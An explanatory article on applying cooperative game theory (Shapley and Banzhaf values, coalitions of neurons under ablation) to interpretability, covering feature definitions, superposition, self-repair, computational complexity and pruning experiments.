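# Finding features in neural networks with cooperative game theory

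## Neurons, features and cooperative games

Cooperative game theory is the mathematical study of what groups of players can achieve together, how they can share the result, and which groups will stay together. The players are usually people or institutions, such as voters, firms or political parties. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, treat a network's neurons as the players. They measure how well the network performs when only some of its neurons are working, and use the results to look for groups of neurons that belong together. They hope that each such group represents one thing, such as how much a question and a document overlap in meaning.

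Treating the parts of a network as a team predates language models and goes back to lesion analysis, which infers what a part does from what the system loses when that part is damaged. In 2004, Keinan, Ruppin and colleagues used game theory to analyze lesions in biological and artificial networks. The main attempt on language models is *Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025), which looked for groups of cooperating neurons in models that score how relevant a document is to a query.

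### What a neuron is

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the hidden vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Many recent models use a gated MLP, which Chowdhury and colleagues write like this, with h for the vector that enters and h′ for the MLP's output:

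z_up = W_up h

z_gate = W_gate h

g = SiLU(z_gate) ⊙ z_up

h′ = W_down g

The "up" and "gate" matrices each project h into a wider space. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative numbers almost to zero. ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The "down" matrix brings the result back to the original width. A neuron is one entry of g, that is, one channel of this wide middle layer.

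If a neuron's up value is 2 and its gate value is 3, SiLU of the gate value is about 2.86 and the neuron's activation is about 5.7. If the gate value is −3 instead, SiLU gives about −0.14 and the activation is about −0.3, so the neuron is nearly inactive even though its up value is the same. Each neuron has two sets of weights that read from the hidden vector (one row of W_gate and one row of W_up) and one set that writes back to it (one column of W_down). The MLP's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

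Neurons in the same layer combine only by addition. If two of them have a joint effect on the model's answer that differs from the sum of their separate effects, the difference must come from later steps that process the total nonlinearly.

Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model used in much of this work, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or nearly 459,000 in total.

There is more reason to interpret a single entry of g than a single entry of the hidden vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to a hidden vector and undo it in the weights that read from that vector, the model computes exactly what it did before, so the vector's individual entries have no special standing. This doesn't work in the middle of an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry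 separately and the result depends on which entries it gets. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis encourages training to align meaningful quantities with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for the smallest set of units that could reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Sets from the middle of the MLP were about a hundred times smaller than sets from the entries of its output.

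### Features, and the trouble with single neurons

From here on, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the text being in French, the subject of the sentence being plural, or a query term occurring in the document. A property that can be read off the activations but makes no difference to what the model does would not count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise requires a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal effect on it.

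No definition of a feature has won general acceptance. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last but admitted that it was slightly circular. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still listed the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. Nobody can therefore check the output of a method that claims to find features, game-theoretic or not, against an agreed answer.

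The simplest way to look for features is to check what makes each neuron fire. Early work on image models did this, in the spirit of the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which takes the single neuron as the functional unit of the nervous system. This worked for some neurons, but others had no clear interpretation. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study of the image classifier ResNet50 by Dreyer and colleagues, who found one neuron that responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

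Neurons like these, which respond to several unrelated features, are called polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemanticity as widespread in language models too, and as a fundamental obstacle to explaining neurons individually.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a very small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, when each feature was usually absent, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it kept all five, arranged as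 a regular pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either neighbour's direction gives 0.31 instead of zero. A reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.81, but a function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes this error. The remaining error is tolerable as long as features rarely occur together. If the two dimensions are two neurons, however, each neuron responds, positively or negatively, to at least four of the five features, and examining either one alone won't reveal the pentagon.

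Superposition in large models is less certain than the popularity of the idea suggests. Barez and colleagues note that it remains a hypothesis there, and that Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can become polysemantic even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

Interpreting neurons one at a time can fail in two ways. A neuron may take part in many features, so that the inputs that excite it seem unrelated. A feature may also be spread over many neurons, so that none of them looks important by itself. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report that in image networks, weighted combinations of neurons were on average easier to interpret than single neurons. Much of the field also works with combinations, training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations in terms of new directions.

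A small set of neurons can still account for a behaviour. Using a better method for ranking neurons, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 of the model's hundreds of thousands were enough to reproduce almost all of its preference for the correct verb form. That set is roughly as compact as the best sets of sparse-autoencoder features. A method could therefore keep the neurons as they are and identify which of them work together.

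### Neurons as players

A cooperative game consists of a set N of players and a value function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S. A coalition is any set of players, including a single player or all of them, and the empty coalition has value 0. *Feature Attribution* (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes, gives the example of a parliament in which three parties hold three, two and one of the six seats and a bill needs four votes. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 otherwise. The largest party can pass it with either of the others, but the two smaller parties together are one vote short. A partition divides the players into coalitions so that each player belongs to exactly one.

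To treat a network as a game, we have to define what it means for a neuron to be absent. Researchers use ablation, which replaces the neuron's contribution with a reference value. The reference may be zero, the neuron's average over many inputs, or its value before the model was fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task). Then v(S) can be the network's score on some task with the neurons in S intact and the rest ablated, minus its score with every neuron ablated, so that the empty coalition has value 0.

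Given v, the theory can take up three different problems.

- How should the players share the credit for the total? The best-known solution, the Shapley value, gives each player one number.
- How strongly do players interact? Here the answer attaches to a pair or a larger set, and records whether its members achieve more or less together than their separate effects would suggest.
- Which groups hold together? The answer is a partition that is stable, in the sense that no set of players would do better by leaving to form a coalition of its own.

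Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. Two neurons can receive equal credit because they do the same job, because each is useless without the other, or because they do unrelated jobs that matter equally. A list of credits looks the same in all three cases, but finding features requires telling them apart.

Chowdhury and colleagues propose treating the neurons of a layer as players and looking for features in the coalitions they form. They first score how strongly pairs of neurons interact, then use the scores to partition the layer into coalitions. They call a positive score synergy, meaning that the two neurons produce something neither could alone, and a negative score redundancy, meaning that their contributions overlap. Each coalition may act as a unit that computes something recognisable, such as a statistic about how often the query's words appear in the document.

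One objection to treating neurons as players is that they have no preferences and do not bargain or leave coalitions. Chowdhury and colleagues grant that neurons are not literally rational and offer an evolutionary analogy in which training preserves whatever reduces the model's error. Many neurons reduce error only in combination, so groups of them survive training together. The analogy is suggestive, but it does not show that training produces stable coalitions in the game-theoretic sense. Measures of credit and interaction do not depend on the analogy, since they are calculated directly from v. The objection matters for stability, where the theory assumes that players have preferences and someone must define them for neurons.

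### A network of four neurons

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose a network has four neurons, A, B, C and D, and a task with two parts worth one point each. The first part needs both A and B. The second needs C or D, and either will do. In symbols:

v = AND(A,B) + OR(C,D)

AND(A,B) equals 1 when both of its neurons are intact and 0 otherwise, while OR(C,D) equals 1 when at least one of its neurons is intact. The full network scores 2. Four players form sixteen coalitions, and these are the telling ones:

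| Intact neurons | AND(A,B) | OR(C,D) | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only, or B only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C only, or D only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, D (A ablated) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, D (B ablated) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, D (C ablated) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B, C (D ablated) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ablating A or B alone from the full network lowers the score by 1, while ablating C or D alone doesn't change it. Ablating C and D together, however, lowers the score from 2 to 1, so an analyst who tested only one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that both could be safely deleted. The four individual drops add up to 2, the full score, so their total gives no sign of the error.

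The opposite test starts with every neuron ablated and restores one at a time. In this test, C and D are worth 1 point each and A and B are worth nothing, which also adds up to 2. Both tests are reasonable ways to examine single neurons, but they produce opposite rankings, and neither shows that the network consists of two pairs. Only the values of v for larger groups contain that information.

Real networks contain cases much like the second pair. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons across six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They used no game theory to find these neurons, but clustered neurons that tend to matter on the same prompts. To see how the six neurons' effects combine, they ablated all other MLP neurons in those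 layers, except four that are important on a large share of all prompts, and then removed the six in every possible combination. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions are unchanged and grows as they differ more from the original.

The average damage was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, 0.06 to 0.07 with any one of them missing, and 4.56 with all six missing. A search that ablated the neurons one at a time would therefore have missed all six. The neurons did not contribute equally. Keeping only the strongest one limited the damage to 0.68, but the other five could compensate almost fully when it was missing.

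Other groups behave differently. In one group that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, Shilov and colleagues found that removing a single neuron raised the damage from 0.05 to 7.37.

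## What a group of neurons is worth

A neural network has no equivalent of the parliamentary rules that determine what a coalition of parties can do, so the analyst has to construct the value function, which assigns a worth to each coalition of neurons. This takes four decisions: what counts as a player, where to measure the payoff, what to put in place of an absent player, and which inputs to average over. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, consider the value function the most significant choice in any explanation built on a cooperative game. A rule for sharing credit only summarises the values of the coalitions, so it can't correct for a badly chosen value function.

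### The analyst's choices

The players can be neurons, the filters of an image network, attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part), or directions in activation space that some other procedure has learned. They can also be the connections between components, so that a component's output can reach one later component but not another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that this choice greatly affects the measured accuracy of circuits, which are subsets of a model's components meant to perform a task by themselves. In models with at least 410 million parameters, circuits kept 35–90% accuracy when the researchers zeroed whole components outside them, but at most 0.5% when the researchers zeroed individual connections instead.

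The payoff can be the model's loss, a probability, or a logit (the raw score the model gives a possible answer before converting scores to probabilities). Suppose two neurons each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, whatever the other does. They don't interact when the payoff is the logit, but they can when it is the probability, computed here by applying the S-shaped logistic function to the logit. On a hard input, where the logit is −4 with both neurons ablated, the probability is 0.02 with neither neuron, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both. The interaction is 0.50 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.02 = +0.28, which is synergy. On an easy input, where the logit is 0 with both ablated, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the interaction is −0.28, which is redundancy.

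The same example shows why the choice of inputs matters. The two neurons interact on every input, but their interaction averages to zero over equal numbers of hard and easy inputs.

A group's value also depends on where in the network the analyst measures the payoff. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied heads that help a model pick the right one of two names from earlier in a sentence. They coarsely rounded the weights of ten such heads in a small model, Pythia-410M. The heads' direct contribution to the answer, before any response from the rest of the network, fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's final output fell by only 0.54. A game scored on direct contributions would therefore put the loss at about three times what a game scored on the final output would.

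The simplest replacement for an absent neuron's activation is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network. If a neuron's activation is close to 5 on every input, zero ablation removes its whole contribution, while mean ablation changes almost nothing because it removes only the neuron's variation around its mean. Using the activation from before fine-tuning defines another game, in which a neuron that fine-tuning left unchanged is worth nothing, even if the original model relied on it heavily.

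The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much accuracy on grammar tests fell under each method. The two sets of results correlated at 0.988 or higher in five model families, where average activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations often are not.

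The choice of replacement value can also create or remove a finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits appeared slightly specialised for the kind of input they were extracted from. This effect was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input. The effect was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it changed direction in two models under zero ablation.

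### Cooperation within a layer

No neuron in an MLP layer reads another's output, so removing one leaves the activations of the others as they were. As before, h is the incoming vector. Write g_i for the activation of neuron i, d_i for its column of W_down, and r_i for the reference value that replaces its activation when it is absent. With coalition S intact, the vector after the layer, including the part that bypasses the MLP, is

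h + Σ(i in S) g_i d_i + Σ(i not in S) r_i d_i

Suppose that the payoff is a linear function of this vector, w · (vector) + b. Subtracting the score with every neuron ablated gives

v(S) = Σ(i in S) (g_i − r_i)(w · d_i)

Each neuron has its own term, which doesn't depend on the others. For any two neurons i and j, and any set T of other intact neurons, the pairwise interaction is

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T) = 0

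because i's term enters once with a plus and once with a minus, as does j's, and the terms from T cancel too. The result is exactly zero on every input, so averaging over more inputs won't change it. Nor will a different reference value, as long as r_i doesn't depend on which other neurons are absent. In such a game no way of grouping the layer is worth more than any other. (The layer-local score of Chowdhury and colleagues, as they define it, is linear in this sense.)

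In a small example, the incoming vector is (0, 3). Neuron P has activation 2 and output column (2, 0), so it adds (4, 0). Neuron Q has activation 1 and output column (5, 9), so it adds (5, 9). An absent neuron adds nothing. The linear payoff is the first entry of the resulting vector. The table compares it with two nonlinear payoffs. One subtracts 5 from the first entry and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The other takes the first entry after dividing the vector by its length, a simplified form of the normalisation that transformers apply between layers.

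| Intact neurons | Vector | First entry | ReLU(first entry − 5) | First entry after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | (4, 3) | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Q | (5, 12) | 5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| P, Q | (9, 12) | 9 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Interaction | | 0 | +4 | −0.58 |

The same two neurons, with the same activations, can be independent, synergistic or redundant depending on the computation applied to them. With the ReLU, they are synergistic because neither neuron alone gets the total above 5. With normalisation, the interaction is negative even though Q does not duplicate P, because Q lengthens the vector and so reduces P's contribution.

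The earlier four-neuron network, v = AND(A,B) + OR(C,D), therefore can't be built as a single layer with a linear readout, but it can be built with one more layer. If a, b, c and d are 1 for intact neurons and 0 for ablated ones, then AND(A,B) is ReLU(a + b − 1) and OR(C,D) is c + d − ReLU(c + d − 1). Neurons in different layers are less restricted because an earlier neuron can change the activation of a later one.

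### States that the network never meets

A common objection to ablation is that it puts the network in states that no real input would produce, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. The objection is more serious for games than for tests of single neurons, because evaluating a random coalition means ablating about half the players at once.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how the network responds to those activations. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that activation patching, which replaces activations with values from another run, gives estimates that contain interaction effects, and that these effects grow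 with the distance between the original and replacement values. Some apparent synergy between neurons could therefore come from how far the intervention moved their activations.

The usual fixes replace a neuron's activation with a more natural value. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average, but a neuron that is always either 0 or 10 may average 5, a value it never takes. Resampling guarantees that each value occurs naturally, but the combination of values may not. Optimal ablation picks the constant that harms the model's performance least. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) kept mean ablation after finding in early trials that a resampling test was much harder to satisfy. It acknowledges the objection that mean values can also take a model off its usual distribution.

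Researchers can also repeat an experiment with several replacements. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to give sums that were one too large. Ablating certain heads returned the model to ordinary addition, whether the replacements were zeros, means or values specific to each input. This agreement makes an artefact less likely, but it was shown for only one set of heads, and a game may need thousands of coalitions.

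Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that zero, mean and resample ablation are different strengths of one treatment. They pair a true statement with a false one and place a neuron's activation on a scale where +1 is its value on the original statement, −1 is its value on the partner and 0 is the midpoint. If the two activations are 2 and −2, zero ablation lands at the midpoint and just removes the difference between true and false. If they are 6 and 2, it lands at −2, well past the partner's value. An analyst who zeroes the neuron on both pairs therefore unknowingly applies the treatment at two quite different strengths.

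### When the rest of the network compensates

Even with a perfectly natural replacement, later components respond to the loss, which creates another difficulty. When their response makes up for some of the damage, researchers call it self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, where three heads help write the right name in the two-names task. Ablating all three lowers the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

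The backups behave much like neurons C and D in the four-neuron network. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any measurement of single components in the intact model. So they measure each head's effect twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. Known backups outranked other heads 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing.

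Gupta and colleagues measured how much each source contributed to the repair. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. About a third (0.32) came from heads that normally lower the answer's score and now did so less, 0.51 came from the net response of other components, and the small remainder came from final normalisation. Repair also shrank with model size. When the ablated heads' direct contribution was 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered the whole loss and ended slightly above its original score, whereas the 12-billion-parameter version still lost about 0.38. In a cooperative game, heads with the same direct contribution would therefore be worth about nothing in the smaller model and most of that contribution in the larger one. These results come from a single task, though repair also shrank with size in a second model family.

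It is less clear whether the compensating parts switch on only after damage or already oppose the signal in the intact network. Ahmad and colleagues favour the second account. In four models that judged whether statements were true, they varied the signal in one or two key neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later units. For 68 of these units, the contribution changed in proportion to the signal, and for 52 of those 68 it changed in the opposite direction. On this view, the apparent compensation after ablation is only the loss of opposition that was already there. The relationship is linear within the natural range of activations but levels off beyond it. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the units for their visible links to words about truth, so other backups may work differently.

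A later component that responds in exact proportion to the signal removed offsets part of each neuron's effect but, like a linear readout, creates no interaction between neurons in the same layer. A backup with a threshold does create an interaction, so the difference matters for finding groups. Freezing everything after the layer, including the scale of the normalisation, prevents the repair, but it also makes the payoff linear in the layer's output and so removes every interaction within the layer.

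### Too many coalitions

A game with n players has 2ⁿ coalitions. Twenty neurons form about a million coalitions. For the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the number of coalitions has 4,316 digits, and there are about 103 million pairs alone. Sampling can estimate averages over coalitions, but finding a coalition with a desired property is a different problem.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses the search for a small set of neurons that reproduces an MLP's output by itself. For a single input, the paper proves the problem NP-complete. Checking a proposed set takes one run of the network, but no known method finds such a set in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If the set has to work for every possible input, even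 checking it may require a search, and the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is thought to be harder still. The difficulty remains if the network is shallow, or if a set close to the smallest is good enough. Finding a small set whose ablation changes the output on one input is also NP-complete.

Linearity also makes a related problem easy. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studied how to find the smallest set of input values that fixes a model's answer. For a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, it is enough to rank the inputs by importance and test the top k. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for an MLP, however.

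These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it. They suggest an easier target, which is a set that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron necessary for doing so. You can find one by listing the neurons in any order and restoring them from the top. The output is wrong with none restored and right with all restored, so at some point restoring one more neuron must make it right. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about 14 tests for a layer of 14,336 neurons. But the set may also contain thousands of neurons that do nothing.

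Pruning until no single neuron can be removed is slower, and it can still leave neurons that could be removed together. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that combines its components by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One component carries the correct answer, and two others carry identical copies of an irrelevant input. The copies cancel, so the three together give the right output. Removing either copy alone makes the output wrong on some inputs, but removing both leaves it correct.

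Exhaustive testing is still possible once another method has narrowed the candidates to a few neurons. Adolfi and colleagues show that checking whether an output persists under every possible removal within a small group is feasible even in a large network, because the computation required grows exponentially only with the size of the group. Shilov and colleagues could test every combination of their six "an" neurons because there were only 64.

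## Sharing credit among single neurons

An analyst can read all 64 coalition values for six neurons, but a hundred neurons have too many values for anyone to read. The usual remedy is to share the credit among single neurons, most often by the rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

### The Shapley value

Suppose we start with every neuron ablated and restore them one at a time. A neuron's marginal contribution is the change in v when it is restored, and its Shapley value is this contribution averaged over all possible orders. Take the four-neuron network with v = AND(A,B) + OR(C,D). In the order C, A, D, B, neuron C raises v by 1 because it satisfies the OR, A and D add nothing, and B raises v by 1 because it completes the AND. In the reverse order, D and A each raise v by 1, and B and C add nothing.

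A neuron's contribution depends on which neurons returned before it but not on their order, so we can group the orders by coalition:

φ(i) = Σ(S without i) [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the total number of neurons and |S| is the number of neurons in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the neurons in which exactly those in S come before i. For four neurons, this fraction is 1/4 when S is empty or contains all three others, and 1/12 otherwise.

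Neuron A adds a point to every coalition that contains B, namely {B}, {B,C}, {B,D} and {B,C,D}, so its value is 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 0.5. Neuron C adds a point to every coalition that lacks D, namely the empty coalition, {A}, {B} and {A,B}, so its value is 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 0.5. By the same reasoning, B and D each get 0.5.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms. In terms of neurons, they are:

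- Efficiency: the neurons' values add up to v for the full network. Within any single order, each contribution starts from the score at which the previous one ended, so the contributions add up to the full score, and so do their averages.
- Null neurons: a neuron that changes nothing in any coalition gets zero.
- Symmetry: if two neurons make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither, they get the same value.
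- Additivity: if v is the sum of two scores, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for the two scores taken separately.

Accuracy on a test set is an average over single inputs, so by additivity a neuron's value for the whole set is the average of its values on those inputs. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives a practical example in which several hospitals use the same model but are not allowed to share their patients' data. Each hospital can calculate the neurons' values on its own patients, and anyone can then combine the results.

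The nearest relative of the Shapley value is the Banzhaf value, which averages a neuron's marginal contribution over all coalitions of the other neurons with equal weight:

β(i) = [1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹] × Σ(S without i) [v(S with i) − v(S)]

A neuron's Banzhaf value is its average contribution when a fair coin flip decides whether each other neuron is intact. In the four-neuron network, A and C each add a point to four of the eight coalitions of the other neurons, so their Banzhaf values are also 0.5.

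| Measure | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when ablated from the full network | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gain when restored to the ablated network | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The Banzhaf values add up to the full score here, but they often don't. If a task worth one point needs three neurons together, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of only 1/4. This is because the Banzhaf calculation restores each of the other two neurons with probability 1/2, so both are restored only a quarter of the time. If the task needs ten neurons, each has a Shapley value of 0.1 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.002.

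The two rules also differ in the coalition sizes they sample. The Shapley value gives every size the same total weight, from the empty coalition to all the neurons but one. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, the coin flips for the Banzhaf value almost always leave close to half the neurons intact.

Both rules correct the error that single ablation made about C and D, but the AND pair and the OR pair now get the same credit. For any game, we can define another in which a coalition is worth what the full network loses when we ablate it. Il Idrissi and colleagues call this the dual game. The dual of AND(A,B) is OR(A,B), because ablating either neuron is enough to lose the point. If we restore the neurons in some order in the dual game, each contributes as much as it would in the original game with the order reversed. Since the Shapley value averages over all orders, a game and its dual always have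 the same Shapley values. Ten neurons that are all necessary therefore get the same credit as ten that are each sufficient alone.

### From lesions to image classifiers

Lesion researchers were the first to apply these ideas to neural networks. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. An experimenter damages many combinations of a system's elements, measures the system's performance each time, and calculates the elements' Shapley values from the results. Keinan and colleagues applied the method to a model of the neurons that control swimming in the lamprey, and to experiments that cooled parts of the nervous system in cats to deactivate those parts temporarily.

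Biologists can rarely test every combination. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, reanalysed data from experiments on a small worm, *C. elegans*. Other researchers had destroyed sensory neurons with a laser and tested whether the worm could still find attractive chemicals. The data covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs of neurons. Kaufman and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the rest. It explained 65–80% of the variation in the measured results, depending on the chemical. The Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions because they average over many predictions, and the errors tend to cancel if the model has no systematic bias. One pair of neurons had a negative value, which means the worm did better on average without it. Keinan, Sandbank and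 colleagues (2006), in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, adapted the method to artificial networks of up to 100 elements that steered simulated agents in search of food.

Stier, Gianini and colleagues used Shapley values to make networks smaller in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (2019, first published in 2018). They trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, estimated the neurons' values from random samples of coalitions, removed the neurons with the lowest values and briefly retrained the rest. By repeating this, they could remove all but about eight neurons on average and keep accuracy above 90%. But removing neurons at random worked about as well until only about twelve were left. During retraining, the remaining neurons could take over the work of the removed ones, so the ranking mattered only once the network had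 almost no spare capacity.

Ghorbani and Zou applied the idea to a full-size image classifier, Inception-v3, without retraining it. They treated its 17,216 filters as the players. A filter responds to the same pattern at every position in the image, and is the closest thing in such a network to a neuron. The value of a coalition was the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, when the output of every filter outside the coalition was fixed at its mean.

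A single order of 17,216 filters takes that many measurements of accuracy, and a reliable average takes many orders. Ghorbani and Zou reduced the work by looking only for the 100 most valuable filters:

1. Measure the accuracy of the full network and draw a random order of the filters.
2. Ablate the filters in that order and record how much accuracy each ablation costs.
3. Once accuracy falls below a fixed threshold, treat the network as dead and record zero for all remaining filters without running it again.
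4. Update each filter's average and the confidence interval around it.
5. Draw a new order, but measure only those filters whose interval still contains the hundredth-highest average. The others are already clearly inside or outside the top 100.
6. Stop when no uncertain filters remain.

The last three steps are based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of many slot machines in as few plays as possible. Ghorbani and Zou checked the method on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters. Most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from plain sampling.

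Treating a badly damaged network as dead reduced the computation by almost another factor of ten. This suggests that the network was dead for most of each ordering of the filters, so the credit came mainly from coalitions with most filters intact. In a large network, the Shapley value may therefore depend much less on small coalitions than its formula implies.

Ablating the ten most valuable filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Ablating twenty lowered it to 8%, and ablating thirty lowered it to chance. Ablating twenty random filters made no difference. When filters were chosen by neuron conductance, a rival method that estimates importance from gradients, it took about twice as many to do the same damage.

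The same method can find filters that reduce accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou took a version of SqueezeNet that classified faces by gender and evaluated it on a test set with equal numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned women and men. Ablating the filters with the most negative values raised its accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original test data.

In another experiment on Inception-v3, they defined v as the success rate of an attack (tiny changes to an image that make the network misclassify it) minus accuracy on normal images. Ablating the top sixteen filters cut the attack's success from nearly 100% to 0.1% and normal accuracy from 74% to 67%, though an attacker who knew which filters were gone could still design a new attack. The filter ranking in this game correlated at only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy, so a filter's importance depends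 heavily on what the analyst measures.

### Pruning, and why one ranking isn't enough

Pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it takes less computation to run, is a convenient test of these measures because removing neurons according to a bad ranking quickly lowers accuracy. Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues (2023), in *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks*, compared several measures in a method they call Game Theory Assisted Pruning. They tested the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and a biased Banzhaf index, which restores each of the other neurons with probability d instead of one half. They chose d by removing random neurons in varying amounts and finding the network size at which the outputs varied most. Smaller networks usually fail, and in much larger ones few neurons make a difference. For LeNet5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits,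 d was 0.225.

They then reduced LeNet5 to about that size in three ways. Calculating the values once and keeping the highest-ranked neurons gave 58.5% accuracy. Removing a few neurons at a time and recalculating after each round gave 87.1%. Starting with no neurons and adding a few at a time, again recalculating after each round, gave 91.6%.

The four-neuron network shows why recalculating helps so much. All four neurons start at 0.5, so they tie in the ranking. Removing C first leaves the score at 2 but raises D's value to 1, which protects D in the next round. Without recalculation, D would still be at 0.5 and might be removed next, which would lower the score by a point. The danger grows with redundancy. If any one of ten neurons can supply the same point, each has a value of 0.1, and a rule that deletes every neuron below 0.15 will delete all ten and lose that point.

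No measure was best in every test. With a single calculation on LeNet5, the biased Banzhaf index did best and the plain Banzhaf value did poorly. With repeated removal, the biased index did much worse than both the plain Banzhaf value and the Shapley value. On two text classifiers with three layers of 256 neurons, the Shapley value beat the Banzhaf value.

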